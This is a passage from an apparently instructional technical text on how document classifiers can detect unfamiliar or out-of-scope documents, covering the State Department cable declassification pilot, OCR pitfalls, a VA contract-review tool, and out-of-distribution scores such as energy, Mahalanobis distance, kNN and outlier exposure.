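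In the second quality check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of a sample of 2,037 cables that the model had marked for declassification. The department accepted the model's decision on about 80% of the year's cables, or some 97,000. If the sample was typical, reviewers would have objected to nearly 500 of those. The department exempted about 2% of the 1998 cables, compared with 3.47% of the 1997 test set. The new cables may have held fewer secrets, the guidance may have changed, or the model may have missed some secrets. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

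Some undecided cables did not fit well under either label, "declassify" or "exempt". Charlston wrote that the algorithm had trouble with classified information from other agencies. Staff must refer a cable containing such information to the agency concerned, and neither label covers referral. The department was still improving a separate model for referrals in June 2024.

Researchers had encountered several of these difficulties more than a decade earlier. In *Security classification using automated learning (SCALE)*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, Brown and Charlebois (2010) trained classifiers to separate classified from unclassified text in hundreds of declassified government documents about Afghanistan, China and the Philippines. Accuracy was about 80%. When they left documents unlabelled because their algorithms had not reached a satisfactory decision, accuracy on the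 rest rose above 90%.

They also found that the classifiers were highly sensitive to a document's topic and to changes in security policy. The most informative word in the Afghanistan collection was "refugee", which reflects that collection's subject more than secrecy in general. A classifier that relies on such a word has little evidence to use when the next batch concerns missile sales. Leaving uncertain documents unlabelled helps only if the classifier is uncertain about the new topic.

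### From cables to classified email

The project charter warned that existing review methods would fail on classified email and other electronic records from the early 2000s, which began to reach the 25-year limit in 2025. Federal News Network reported that the department was considering the model for email and other records. Email would be a new scope in almost every respect, with loose formatting, long quoted threads and attachments of any file type. It would also start with fewer labelled examples, because reviewers would have had few old emails to decide on before the large volumes arrived. At a public meeting transcribed in OGIS's *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), Stein explained that agencies had little email in the late 1990s, and even less that was classified.

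The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables, and staff were trying the approach on a different file format and designing a dashboard to monitor the model. Stein's earlier slides list "challenges when new data sets/types introduced" among the pilot's lessons but give no details. In FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, an article in a series that Microsoft paid for, he said the department had to keep training the model as world events changed.

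The June 2024 presentation appears to be the latest detailed public account, so it is unclear whether the model now handles email. An outside committee that received regular updates on declassification cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PRIA's summary of the official notice, *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

### Checks that need no familiarity score

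A post room can enforce much of its scope statement with simple rules that run before the classifier, although it cannot make all its documents arrive in one format from one source, as cables do.

Software can identify a file's type from its first few bytes, which is safer than relying on the file extension. A page count catches empty files and bundles. A 40-page scan probably contains several documents, which no single label will fit. Page position also matters because most images in the tobacco benchmark are first pages, so a classifier trained on them has had few examples of later pages.

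A language check uses text from OCR, so the OCR engine has to support the document's language. An engine set to English may turn the doctor's Polish letter into broken words. The letter then fails the check for garbled text, and the clerk who receives it sees a misleading reason for the failure.

Whether a page counts as empty depends on the OCR engine. Larson and Leach ran two engines, Amazon's Textract and the free program Tesseract, over the benchmark's 400,000 pages. Textract found no text on 15,979 pages and Tesseract on 13,833, but only 4,253 pages were empty for both. A second engine is therefore worth trying before an "empty" letter goes to a person. The check also needs to run on each page, and even then a half-scanned letter like the one in the Whitemail example may contain enough words to pass.

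Software can detect garbled text by counting how many of the extracted words appear in a dictionary. The office should add drug names, place names and benefit codes to that dictionary, or ordinary medical letters will fail the check.

Some pages are readable but are not documents. The benchmark contains hundreds of copies of a notice that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them filed under "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels assigned every copy in the test set to that category. A detector might also miss the notice, because a page that occurs hundreds of times in the training data should closely match that data. Checking the text against a list of known phrases catches the notice. In a post room, the list could include phrases from separator sheets and scanner error pages.

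Handwriting is harder to detect with a rule, but some OCR engines mark each word as printed or handwritten. Larson and Leach gave a simple word-counting classifier two extra inputs, the number of words on the page and the share that Textract had marked as handwritten. Its accuracy on handwritten pages from outside the benchmark rose from 65.9% to 93.8%, which suggests that the signal is good enough for an entry check. But if the check refused all handwriting, claimants who write by hand would have to wait for a clerk every time, and they may include many older people and people without a computer.

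### How text recognition creates unfamiliar documents

OCR errors can make an ordinary document look unlike those a classifier was trained on. Faint print may turn "hospital" into "hosp1tai". A classifier that counts words has no weight for that string, and a language model splits it into fragments that rarely occur together in normal text. OCR can also skip lines, or run two columns together so that the sentences make no sense.

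How much this matters depends on the document. On letters and memos, Larson and Leach found that the text from Textract and Tesseract typically shared 87–88% of its words. On handwritten pages the figure was 9%, so the two engines produced mostly different text. Nobody has correct transcriptions of these pages, so the comparison cannot show which engine was right.

Larson and Leach then trained identical classifiers on each engine's text and tested them on text from the same engine. Textract gave the higher accuracy every time. The difference was 4.1 percentage points for LayoutLM (which also uses the position of words on the page), about 6 for the text models BERT and RoBERTa, and 8.3 for a word-counting classifier. Accuracy varied less for UDoc, an earlier model that also uses the page image, with a difference of only 0.7 points across three engines in its developers' tests.

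Because the training and test text came from the same engine, these figures mostly show how much useful text the weaker engine loses. If an office instead changes engines after training, every letter becomes a shifted document. The closest evidence on this problem is an older result for LayoutLMv2. Its developers reported 95.3% accuracy with a Microsoft engine, but the same trained model scored 88.7% on text from Tesseract. Larson and Leach caution that this was not a controlled experiment.

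The scope statement should therefore include the engine's name and version, and a new test should follow any upgrade. A buyer may have to ask the supplier for the name and version. Of 23 research papers that used an outside engine on the benchmark, 19 named the engine and none measured the quality of its text.

### Contracts judged by their opening pages

Every text model can process only a limited amount of text at once, usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Larson and Leach's tests, BERT and RoBERTa use only the first 512 tokens of a page. The average page from a scientific publication in the benchmark has 628 words by Textract's count, so a single page can be too long. Software can cut off the excess without an error message, and the classifier then labels the beginning as if it were the whole document.

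In March 2025, a tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, judged contracts in this way. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), finished a first version on his second day. He was working under an executive order that gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. ProPublica later obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged.

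The code gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In a second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's term for one that the VA could cancel. Under its instructions, the model had to judge whether the price was reasonable and whether VA staff could do the work themselves. The opening pages of a contract rarely contain enough information to answer either question.

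For one contract, the model marked every field in the first pass "not found". In the second pass it still labelled the contract munchable, on the grounds that nothing showed it involved direct clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica does not establish why the model found no details. They may have come after the cut-off, or the text may have been unreadable. Either way, a rule against classifying documents with no extracted details would have kept this contract from being labelled, and a length check would have flagged every contract the code had cut short.

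The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, though that does not prove the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said its staff review each contract several times before a decision, and Lavingia said no contract ended without human review. He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

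A longer input would have solved only part of the problem. Newer models accept over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one because the VA already had a contract for it. His instructions also left "core medical/benefits" undefined, and the model flagged several contracts for internet service because they were not direct patient care. The lack of a proper definition caused this failure, which could have happened even if the model had processed every page.

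### A decision table for the post room

The office can run its checks in a fixed order and record which one each letter failed. The limits below are invented starting points, which staff would need to adjust using the letters they receive.

| Check | Stops the letter if | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| File type | It is not a PDF from the office's scanners, or will not open | A clerk opens it or asks for another copy |
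| Page count | It has no pages, or more than ten | A clerk rescans it or splits the bundle |
| Known non-documents | The text matches a separator sheet or error page | Software removes the page and logs it |
| Empty text | Any page has fewer than 20 words | A second OCR engine, then a clerk |
| Garbled text | Fewer than 70% of the words are in the dictionary | A second OCR engine, then a clerk |
| Language | The main language is not English | Someone who reads the language |
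| Handwriting | More than half the words are handwritten | A clerk |
| Length | The text exceeds the model's limit | A clerk, or separate labels for each part and refusal if they differ |

These checks can remove three of the ten invented letters from the first section. The photographed form fails on file type, the Polish letter fails on language or garbled text, and the three-page appeal fails on length if the model has a 512-token limit. The classifier gets three of the remaining seven letters wrong, so selective risk drops from 50% to 43% at 70% coverage. Adding the earlier threshold of 0.85 leaves five letters with one error, a selective risk of 20%.

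The checks stopped three letters, including the photographed form, which the classifier would have labelled correctly. They missed all three out-of-scope documents in the set: the summons, the coroner's letter and the school report. Each is a short, typed letter in English from the office's own scanner, and only its content is unfamiliar. The threshold then catches the coroner's letter and the school report, but not the summons.

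## Scores that measure how familiar a document is

The court summons in the last example passed the threshold because its top softmax share, 0.95, was higher than that of most ordinary letters. A different familiarity score might have caught it. Some scores use only the classifier's final outputs, and others need its internal numbers or its training documents, so what a supplier will share limits which scores an office can compute.

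### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Researchers call the top share the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i s_i$$

Here s_i is again the share of label i. MSP needs only the probabilities that most classifiers report, but it does not reflect the overall level of the logits.

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one letter logits of 4, 1 and 0.5, and another letter logits of 10, 7 and 6.5. Every logit of the second letter is 6 higher, but both letters get a top share of 0.93. Two other scores keep the level. MaxLogit is simply the highest logit, here 4 and 10. The energy score combines all the logits:

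$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1, and log is the natural logarithm. For the first letter, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to 59.0, and the logarithm of that is about 4.1. For the second letter, the result is about 10.1. If familiar letters mostly score around 10, a threshold of 7 separates the two letters, accepting the second and rejecting the first, which no threshold on the top share can do.

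Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the logarithm of the top share equals the highest logit (MaxLogit) minus the energy score. When one label dominates, that logarithm is close to zero, so MaxLogit and the energy score are nearly equal. With five labels, they differ by at most log 5, or about 1.6.

Their paper also gives a real example much like the two letters. A network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a familiar photograph a top share of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of the top share reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. On a harder task with 100 categories, the average fell only from 80% to 74%, and on pictures of surface textures the first network's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.85.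 For scanned documents, Larson and Leach found neither score consistently better across 13 models.

The way a network computes its logits helps explain the mixed results. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers the network has calculated from the document. A letter full of phrases that were common in training tends to produce strong features and therefore high logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs (in their sign convention, described below) because it pushes up the logit of the correct label. But the usual training objective depends only on the shares, so it does not require familiar letters to have a high overall level of logits. An office therefore has to check whether this tendency holds for its own post.

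The tendency can fail in ordinary ways. Some simple text classifiers add a weight for every occurrence of a word, so a summons that mentions a hearing eight times gets eight times the weight it would get for one mention. A long summons could then have a higher energy score than a short, genuine appeal.

The sign of the energy score varies between papers, so anyone reading a supplier's code should check it. Larson and Leach define energy as above. Liu and colleagues and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) put a minus sign in front, so a high energy in their formulas means an unfamiliar input. A system that mixed up the two conventions would reject the most familiar letters and accept the least familiar.

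### Unfamiliar or merely ambiguous

A low top share can mean that the letter is strange, or only that two labels overlap. Suppose the appellant who writes three pages about her illness gets a logit of 8 for medical evidence and 7.8 for appeal, with the rest near zero. Her top share is only 55%, although hers is a familiar kind of letter. Its MaxLogit score is 8 and its energy score is 8.6, so it would count as familiar under either measure.

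Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because of this problem, which gets worse as the list of labels grows and more of them resemble each other. They trained a network to recognise 365 kinds of scene and tested it on five sets of unfamiliar images. Replacing the top share with MaxLogit reduced the average FPR95 from 53% to 37%. Most of that reduction came from computer-generated blobs, where FPR95 fell from 59% to 6%. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the closest equivalent to a summons among appeals, FPR95 was 88% with the top share and 89% with MaxLogit.

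A post room may want to refuse ambiguous letters as well as unfamiliar ones. When two labels are nearly tied, the classifier often picks the wrong one, so refusing such letters lowers selective risk. The top share is therefore a reasonable score for catching ordinary mistakes, while MaxLogit and energy are meant to catch unfamiliar letters. An office can set a threshold for both kinds of score and refuse a letter that fails either, but this lowers coverage.

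MaxLogit has a clearer advantage if a letter can have several labels, such as a change of address and a payment query. Softmax does not suit such a classifier because its scores must add up to 100%, so a higher score for one label lowers the others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods on photographs containing several objects, and AUROC was 19.6 percentage points lower with softmax than with MaxLogit.

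All the output scores also miss some differences between documents. A common text model, BERT, describes a document with 768 features. If the last layer reduces these to five logits, there are at least 763 independent ways to change the features without changing any logit. An unfamiliar letter can therefore differ greatly from the training letters and still get the same top share, MaxLogit and energy. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) attempts to fix weaknesses in the energy score. The alternative is to measure familiarity from the features themselves.

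### Distance to a centre or to a neighbour

Features place each document at a point in a space, and documents that the model treats as similar lie close together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new document is from the centre of each label, allowing for how widely the training documents spread in each direction. The method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). In its basic form, developers compute the average features of the training documents for each label c, which gives the centre μ_c. They then compute a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the features vary around the centres and how they vary together. The score of a new document with features f(x) is

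$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Because of the minus sign, a smaller distance gives a higher score. The original method also changes each input slightly and combines the distances from several layers of the network, using weights that developers have to fit.

Suppose each document is described by two features, and four training appeals lie at (1, 2), (5, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 3), so their centre is (3, 2). Four medical letters lie at (1, 8), (5, 8), (3, 7) and (3, 9), so their centre is (3, 8). Around each centre, the average squared deviation is 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the two features do not vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a document to a centre is then the squared horizontal gap divided by 2, plus the squared vertical gap divided by 0.5.

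A new appeal arrives at (6, 2) and a court summons at (3, 5). Each is a straight-line distance of 3 from the nearest centre. The appeal's squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 / 2 = 4.5, and the summons's is 9 / 0.5 = 18. The summons's value is four times as large because the training letters vary less vertically than horizontally.

This correction can greatly improve detection. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 harmless and 2,000 toxic texts, using features from a language model. Ordinary distance from the average harmless text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance.

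The k-nearest-neighbour score, or kNN, uses no centres. It is the distance from the new document to its k-th closest training document, again with a minus sign:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Here x_(k) is the k-th closest training document and the bars mean ordinary distance. The table gives the distances for both new letters, before the minus sign is applied.

| Measure | New appeal at (6, 2) | Summons at (3, 5) |
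|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance to the nearest centre | 3 | 3 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.5 | 18 |
| Distance to the nearest training letter (k = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Distance to the second nearest (k = 2) | 3.2 | 2 |

The appeal looks more familiar than the summons with k = 1, but less familiar with k = 2. Having only eight training letters exaggerates the problem, but k still needs testing. The summons's two nearest neighbours are an appeal and a medical letter, which would make a clerk suspicious, but the basic kNN score ignores their labels.

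Mahalanobis distance gives misleading scores when one label covers several kinds of document. Suppose half the appeals arrive on a form, with features near (1, 2), and half are free-form letters, with features near (9, 2). Their centre is (5, 2), where there are no appeals. A summons at (5, 2) would get a distance of zero, the score for the most familiar document possible, although the nearest training appeal is about 4 away. The kNN score would show the summons as less familiar, because it uses distances to individual training documents instead of the distance to a centre.

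Both methods need the features and a set of training documents. For Mahalanobis distance, developers can delete the documents once they have calculated the centres and the covariance matrix. But for 768 features, that matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and estimating them well takes many letters. With fewer letters than features, the matrix has no inverse, so developers must simplify it first. A kNN system has to keep the features of every training letter it searches. These features come from individual people's letters, so an office should settle whether they count as personal data and what happens to them when a claimant's file is due for deletion.

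A single misfiled document can also make a kNN score unreliable when k is small. If somebody left a summons in the training set under "appeal", the next summons has a close neighbour and passes as familiar.

### Features before and after fine-tuning

Most text classifiers start as a pre-trained model, which has learned from a large amount of general text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled letters. Each layer of the model produces its own features, so a developer who wants to measure distance must choose which layer to use and whether to use the model from before or after fine-tuning.

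Fine-tuning makes the classifier more accurate by drawing letters with the same label together, but it doesn't reward preserving differences that don't help choose a label. A tribunal's letterhead and a claimant's handwriting may be far apart in the pre-trained features. After fine-tuning, a summons on that letterhead that mentions a hearing and a deadline may be placed among claimants' handwritten appeals.

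According to Ganguly and colleagues, Podolskiy and colleagues used distances between text features to detect unfamiliar documents in 2021, and Uppaal and colleagues found in 2023 that pre-trained models are often better at this without fine-tuning. Pre-trained features form one cluster for each broad domain of text. Fine-tuning splits each cluster into pieces, and unfamiliar documents that fall in the gaps between them can go undetected. Ganguly and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning paradox", because the training a classifier needs for its main task damages the features used for detection.

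However, grouping documents by broad domain may be too coarse for sorting a post room's mail. A pre-trained model should separate benefit letters from film reviews, but a summons and an appeal are both official English about a dispute, so they could well be in the same cluster before fine-tuning too.

A later test on documents complicates the advice further. Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification*, compared a dozen existing scores on LayoutLMv3, a model that uses a page's words, layout and image. They also built a new dataset, FinanceDocs, because most public document collections come from the same tobacco litigation and contain poor scans. It has 2,640 examples, taken from digital PDF files, in ten categories that include annual reports, letters to the US financial regulator, articles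 of association from the UK company register, résumés and scientific papers.

In one test, they trained the model on nine FinanceDocs categories and used the résumés as out-of-scope documents. In another, they trained it on all ten categories and used 3,305 tobacco-litigation pages as out-of-scope documents. They then trained it on the tobacco pages, leaving out the advertisements, and tested it with either those advertisements or all of FinanceDocs as out-of-scope documents. The figures are FPR95 averaged over five training runs, and lower is better.

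| Score | FinanceDocs model, résumés | FinanceDocs model, tobacco pages | Tobacco model, advertisements | Tobacco model, FinanceDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top share (MSP) | 40% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| MaxLogit | 41% | 58% | 31% | 15% |
| Energy | 41% | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| kNN | 17% | 59% | 27% | 3% |
| Mahalanobis | 12% | 54% | 16% | 1% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers averaged | 0.6% | 35% | 38% | 0.04% |
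| Mahalanobis, pre-trained and fine-tuned features combined | 31% | 65% | 16% | 4% |

Mahalanobis distance beat every output score in all four tests, though only narrowly on the tobacco pages. Averaging the features of several layers gave the best result in three tests but a much worse one on advertisements. Adding pre-trained features did not help in any test. The tests never used pre-trained features alone, so this does not refute the earlier finding. Still, an office can't assume that the general advice will hold for its own documents.

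The methods would probably do worse in a post room than they did in this test. The in-scope test pages came from the same sources as the training pages, so a detector could do well without having to accept a shifted document. All the in-scope résumés came from a single online collection, which may have a recognisable look. However, the test can also understate performance, because the tobacco pages include 120 résumés that count as out-of-scope even though the model has a résumé label. A system that accepted one and labelled it correctly would be marked wrong.

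### Switching off attention heads

Constantinou and colleagues' own method changes the features before measuring any distance. Models such as BERT and LayoutLMv3 are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads. An attention head calculates how strongly each word, or each patch of the page image, should influence the others. Different heads pick up different patterns, some of which may not help to recognise familiar documents.

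After fine-tuning, a program switches off a random 10% or 20% of the attention heads in every layer and computes the features of the training documents and of some held-back documents from the same categories. It averages each held-back document's similarity to the ten training documents most like it. It repeats this for 25 random selections of heads, keeps the five with the highest average similarity, and averages the features they produce. The system then applies Mahalanobis distance or kNN to those averaged features. The search needs no out-of-scope examples and does not retrain the classifier, but each new document has to go through the model five times, once per selection.

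Head masking helped most clearly on advertisements, where it cut the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 16% to 7%. On résumés, FPR95 fell from 12% to 10%, well within the variation between training runs. On tobacco pages it fell from 54% to 52%, while AUROC dropped slightly, from 0.898 to 0.892. Combining head masking with averaged layers worked better on the tobacco pages, reducing FPR95 from 35% to 30%. The paper describes its improvement on the tobacco pages as marginal. Head masking may be worth trying once an office has a working distance score, but the choice of layers changed the results more.

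### What an average over words hides

A transformer produces one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Developers often average these vectors to get a single point for the whole document. If 20 words in a 400-word letter are unusual, they make up only 5% of that average.

Averaging word vectors can make a document look familiar even when every word in it is unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-word texts. In the familiar texts, one word vector lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In the unfamiliar texts, they lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance computed on the average cannot separate them.

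AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The method learns a set of directions, written w_1 to w_M, and multiplies each word vector z_s by a direction to see how strongly the word points that way. Words with a high result get more weight:

$$a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_t}}, \qquad v_j = \sum_s a_{js}\, w_j^{\top} z_s$$

The setting β controls how much more weight they get. The method computes the same weighted average over all the words in the training texts, which gives a reference value for each direction, and adds up the squared differences:

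$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M} (v_j - \bar{v}_j)^2$$

A small d² means the text is familiar. If β is 0, every word gets equal weight. If there are also as many directions as features, the formula becomes the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average.

With the direction (1, 1) and β = 1, the words of a familiar text in the example give 2 and −2. The first gets 98% of the weight, so the weighted average and the reference value are both about 1.93. Both words of an unfamiliar text give 0, so its average is 0 and its squared difference from the reference value is about 3.7. Training looks for directions that keep this difference small on familiar texts. A penalty stops it from shrinking every direction to zero, which would make all texts look equally familiar.

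Hofmann and colleagues first tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts came from four other sources: CNN and Daily Mail articles, a wider collection of news, Reddit posts, and casual chats. Average FPR95 fell from 27.84%, for the best earlier method, to 4.67%. Earlier methods already recognised Reddit posts and chats, so nearly all of the gain came from news. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, FPR95 fell from 74% to 13%, while plain kNN accepted 99% of them. The improvement is encouraging for a post room, where the difficult letters are the ones that resemble ordinary post.

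On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD reduced average FPR95 only from 77.08% to 70.37%. The detector missed 26% of IT texts, 88% of legal texts and 94% of one set of news sentences. No office could rely on a detector with an average miss rate that high. Some of these texts are arguably shifted rather than out-of-scope, because the model could still translate them, so accepting them might be right.

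Neither experiment involved sorting documents into categories. The closest test used sound recordings, with a model that learned to recognise seven machines and had to detect eight others. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22%, compared with 36% for the top share. It adds little computing time compared with running the language model. Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on particular datasets may not show how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs in general. They also describe a version that learns from examples of unfamiliar text, which belongs with the training methods in the next section.

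### Several models, or a model of the documents

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that developers train separately, usually from different random starting values. The system averages their shares and uses the highest average as the score:

$$s_{\text{ens}}(x) = \max_i \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} s_i^{(m)}$$

M is the number of classifiers, and s_i^(m) is the share that classifier m gives to label i. Suppose three classifiers are each more than 90% confident about the summons, but one labels it appeal, another medical evidence and the third new claim. No label averages much above a third, so the system refuses it. The method fails if the classifiers agree on a wrong label. All three were trained on the same letters, so if "hearing" occurred almost only in appeals, they may all have learned to rely on it. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and running the classifier.

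A density model estimates how probable a document is, without reference to the labels. Language models can do this, because they assign a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity summarises those probabilities over a text of L words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})\right)$$

A document has low perplexity when a language model assigns high probability to its words. Training a language model on an office's letters and refusing any letter with high perplexity often fails, because text can be predictable without resembling the training documents. For example, a scanner error page that repeats one line fifty times has very low perplexity after the first few repetitions.

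In Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation experiment, perplexity, measured on the summary rather than the article, had an AUROC of 0.42 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which is worse than chance. They cite an earlier finding that a summarisation model of this kind, given a CNN article, often produces the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, which would explain why the summaries of unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than those of familiar ones.

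Another, more general reason is that a document can be more probable than any genuine letter and still be quite unlike one. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, and any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But so many sequences have about ten tails that nearly every real series looks like one of them, and 100 heads comes up only once in about 38,000 series.

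Ganguly and colleagues found a similar pattern in text features. Of 10,000 harmless texts, each described by 1,024 numbers, 90% lay in a thin shell around the average and hardly any lay near the average itself. Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness as perplexity here because it rates a document at the exact average as most familiar.

One remedy is to train one language model on the office's letters and another on general text, then score each document by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. Text that is merely predictable gets a high probability from both models, so the ratio doesn't favor it. Ganguly and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation for many uses, and note that it assumes the general model covers every kind of unusual text.

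### Matching the score to the system

When a classifier is bought in, the choice of score often depends on which outputs the supplier provides. If the supplier provides only probabilities, no calculation can recover the energy score. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits by an unknown constant, and the energy computed from them is log 1 = 0 for every document. A buyer who wants to use more than the top probability should therefore ask for logits, and preferably features, before signing the contract.

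The training data may also be unavailable. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that many existing detectors need this data, and propose a way to rescale a trained network's logits without it. Regardless of what the supplier provides, an office can also run a separate, freely available text model on its own correctly sorted letters and compute kNN distances there. That score measures how much a new letter resembles the office's usual post, which may differ from the supplier's training data.

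| Situation | Score to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier returns only a label | kNN in a separate text model, using the office's own letters | A letter can be familiar to the office and new to the classifier |
| The supplier returns probabilities | Top share, plus the same separate kNN score | The top share can be high for a summons |
| The supplier returns logits | Energy or MaxLogit alongside the top share | Long letters with many keywords may look familiar |
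| A letter can carry several labels | MaxLogit | The score says nothing about labels the classifier missed |
| The office has features and many training letters | Mahalanobis distance, tested on several layers | A centre may fall between two kinds of letter |
| One label covers several kinds of document | kNN | Stray training documents, the choice of k, and stored personal data |
| The classifier uses page layout and images | Mahalanobis distance, then head masking if it helps | Five passes for each document, often for a small gain |
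| The letters are long and differ in only a few words | AP-OOD | No published test on casework letters |
| The office can train several classifiers | Ensemble average | The classifiers may share the same mistake |
| Only a language model is available | Ratio of two models' probabilities | Perplexity alone can favour repetitive or stock text |

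## Teaching a model to say that no label fits

The scores in the previous section work on a classifier that is already trained. Developers can also train a classifier to abstain by including training documents that belong in none of the office's queues. They can give these documents a label of their own, or train the classifier to spread its shares evenly over the existing labels for such documents.

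### An extra label for everything else

The benefits office could add a sixth label, "other", and train the classifier to give that label to summonses, school reports and similar post. The shares then add up to 100% across six labels instead of five. If the court summons still gets a logit of 5 for appeal but 7 for "other", "other" gets 88% of the total and the letter goes to a clerk.

Most of the effort goes into finding the examples. About 4,000 out-of-scope letters reach the post room in 20 working days, but they are mixed in with 196,000 others. A log of the letters that staff sent back from the wrong queue is easy to use, though it leaves out misrouted letters that nobody caught. The office also needs to keep shifted documents out of the out-of-scope examples. If staff file photographed claim forms under "other" because the classifier handled them poorly, the next version will label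 valid claims "other".

The main weakness of the "other" label is that it has to cover many kinds of document, but the classifier learns it only from the collected examples. Its logit, like every other logit, is a weighted sum of features, and training raises it for features those examples share, such as the words "defendant" and "headteacher". Suppose another department launches a heating grant next winter and some people send the application form to the benefits office by mistake. The form has a claim number, a payment section and nothing about courts or schools, so the classifier will probably label it "new claim". Staff can add a few dozen of these forms to the training data, but only after the first ones have been misrouted.

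### Training the classifier to be unsure

Outlier exposure keeps the original five labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier on its normal examples and on a second collection of unrelated ones, the outliers. Training minimises a loss with one part for each collection:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in-scope}}\big[-\log s_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log s_i(x')\Big]$$

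Here E is an average, s_y(x) is the share that the model gives to the correct label y for an in-scope letter x, x′ is an outlier, and K is the number of labels. The first part is the usual training objective, and it is close to zero when the correct label gets nearly 100%. The second part is smallest when the model gives every label the same share for an outlier. λ controls how much the outliers count and was 1 in the text experiments.

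With the logits from the first section, the classifier gives the summons a 95% probability for appeal and between 0.6% and 1.7% for each of the other four labels. If the summons were in the outlier collection, its penalty would be 3.65. The lowest possible penalty is log 5, or 1.61, which occurs when every label gets 20%. Each training step therefore lowers the logit for appeal and raises the other four. After training, the highest probability for a similar summons should be not far above 20%, so the classifier would abstain at almost any threshold.

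The outliers don't have to be real misdirected letters. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues took a classifier for the 20 subjects in the newsgroup collection and used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. They tested it on ten other text collections, including film reviews, emails and picture captions. Average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.98. At the threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar texts, the share of newsgroup posts that the system also flagged fell from 42% to 5%. (FPR95 as defined earlier counts the opposite mistake, and suppliers may quote either.)

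A post room should expect a smaller improvement, because most of those test collections are easy to tell from newsgroup posts. Some consist of single sentences, as the Wikipedia outliers did, so text length may also have helped. Harder tests in the same paper used images. A network that recognised 365 kinds of scene was trained with outliers from about 22,000 categories of photograph. Its AUROC rose from 0.42 to 1.00 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene. Another network, for 100 categories of small photographs, improved from 0.754 to 0.757 on ten further categories in the same style. When the ten categories were used for training and the hundred were unfamiliar, AUROC rose more, from 0.88 to 0.93.

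Similarly, a summons closely resembles an appeal. A classifier can learn from Wikipedia sentences to recognise encyclopedia text, but they contain little that would help it distinguish a tribunal's letter from a court's.

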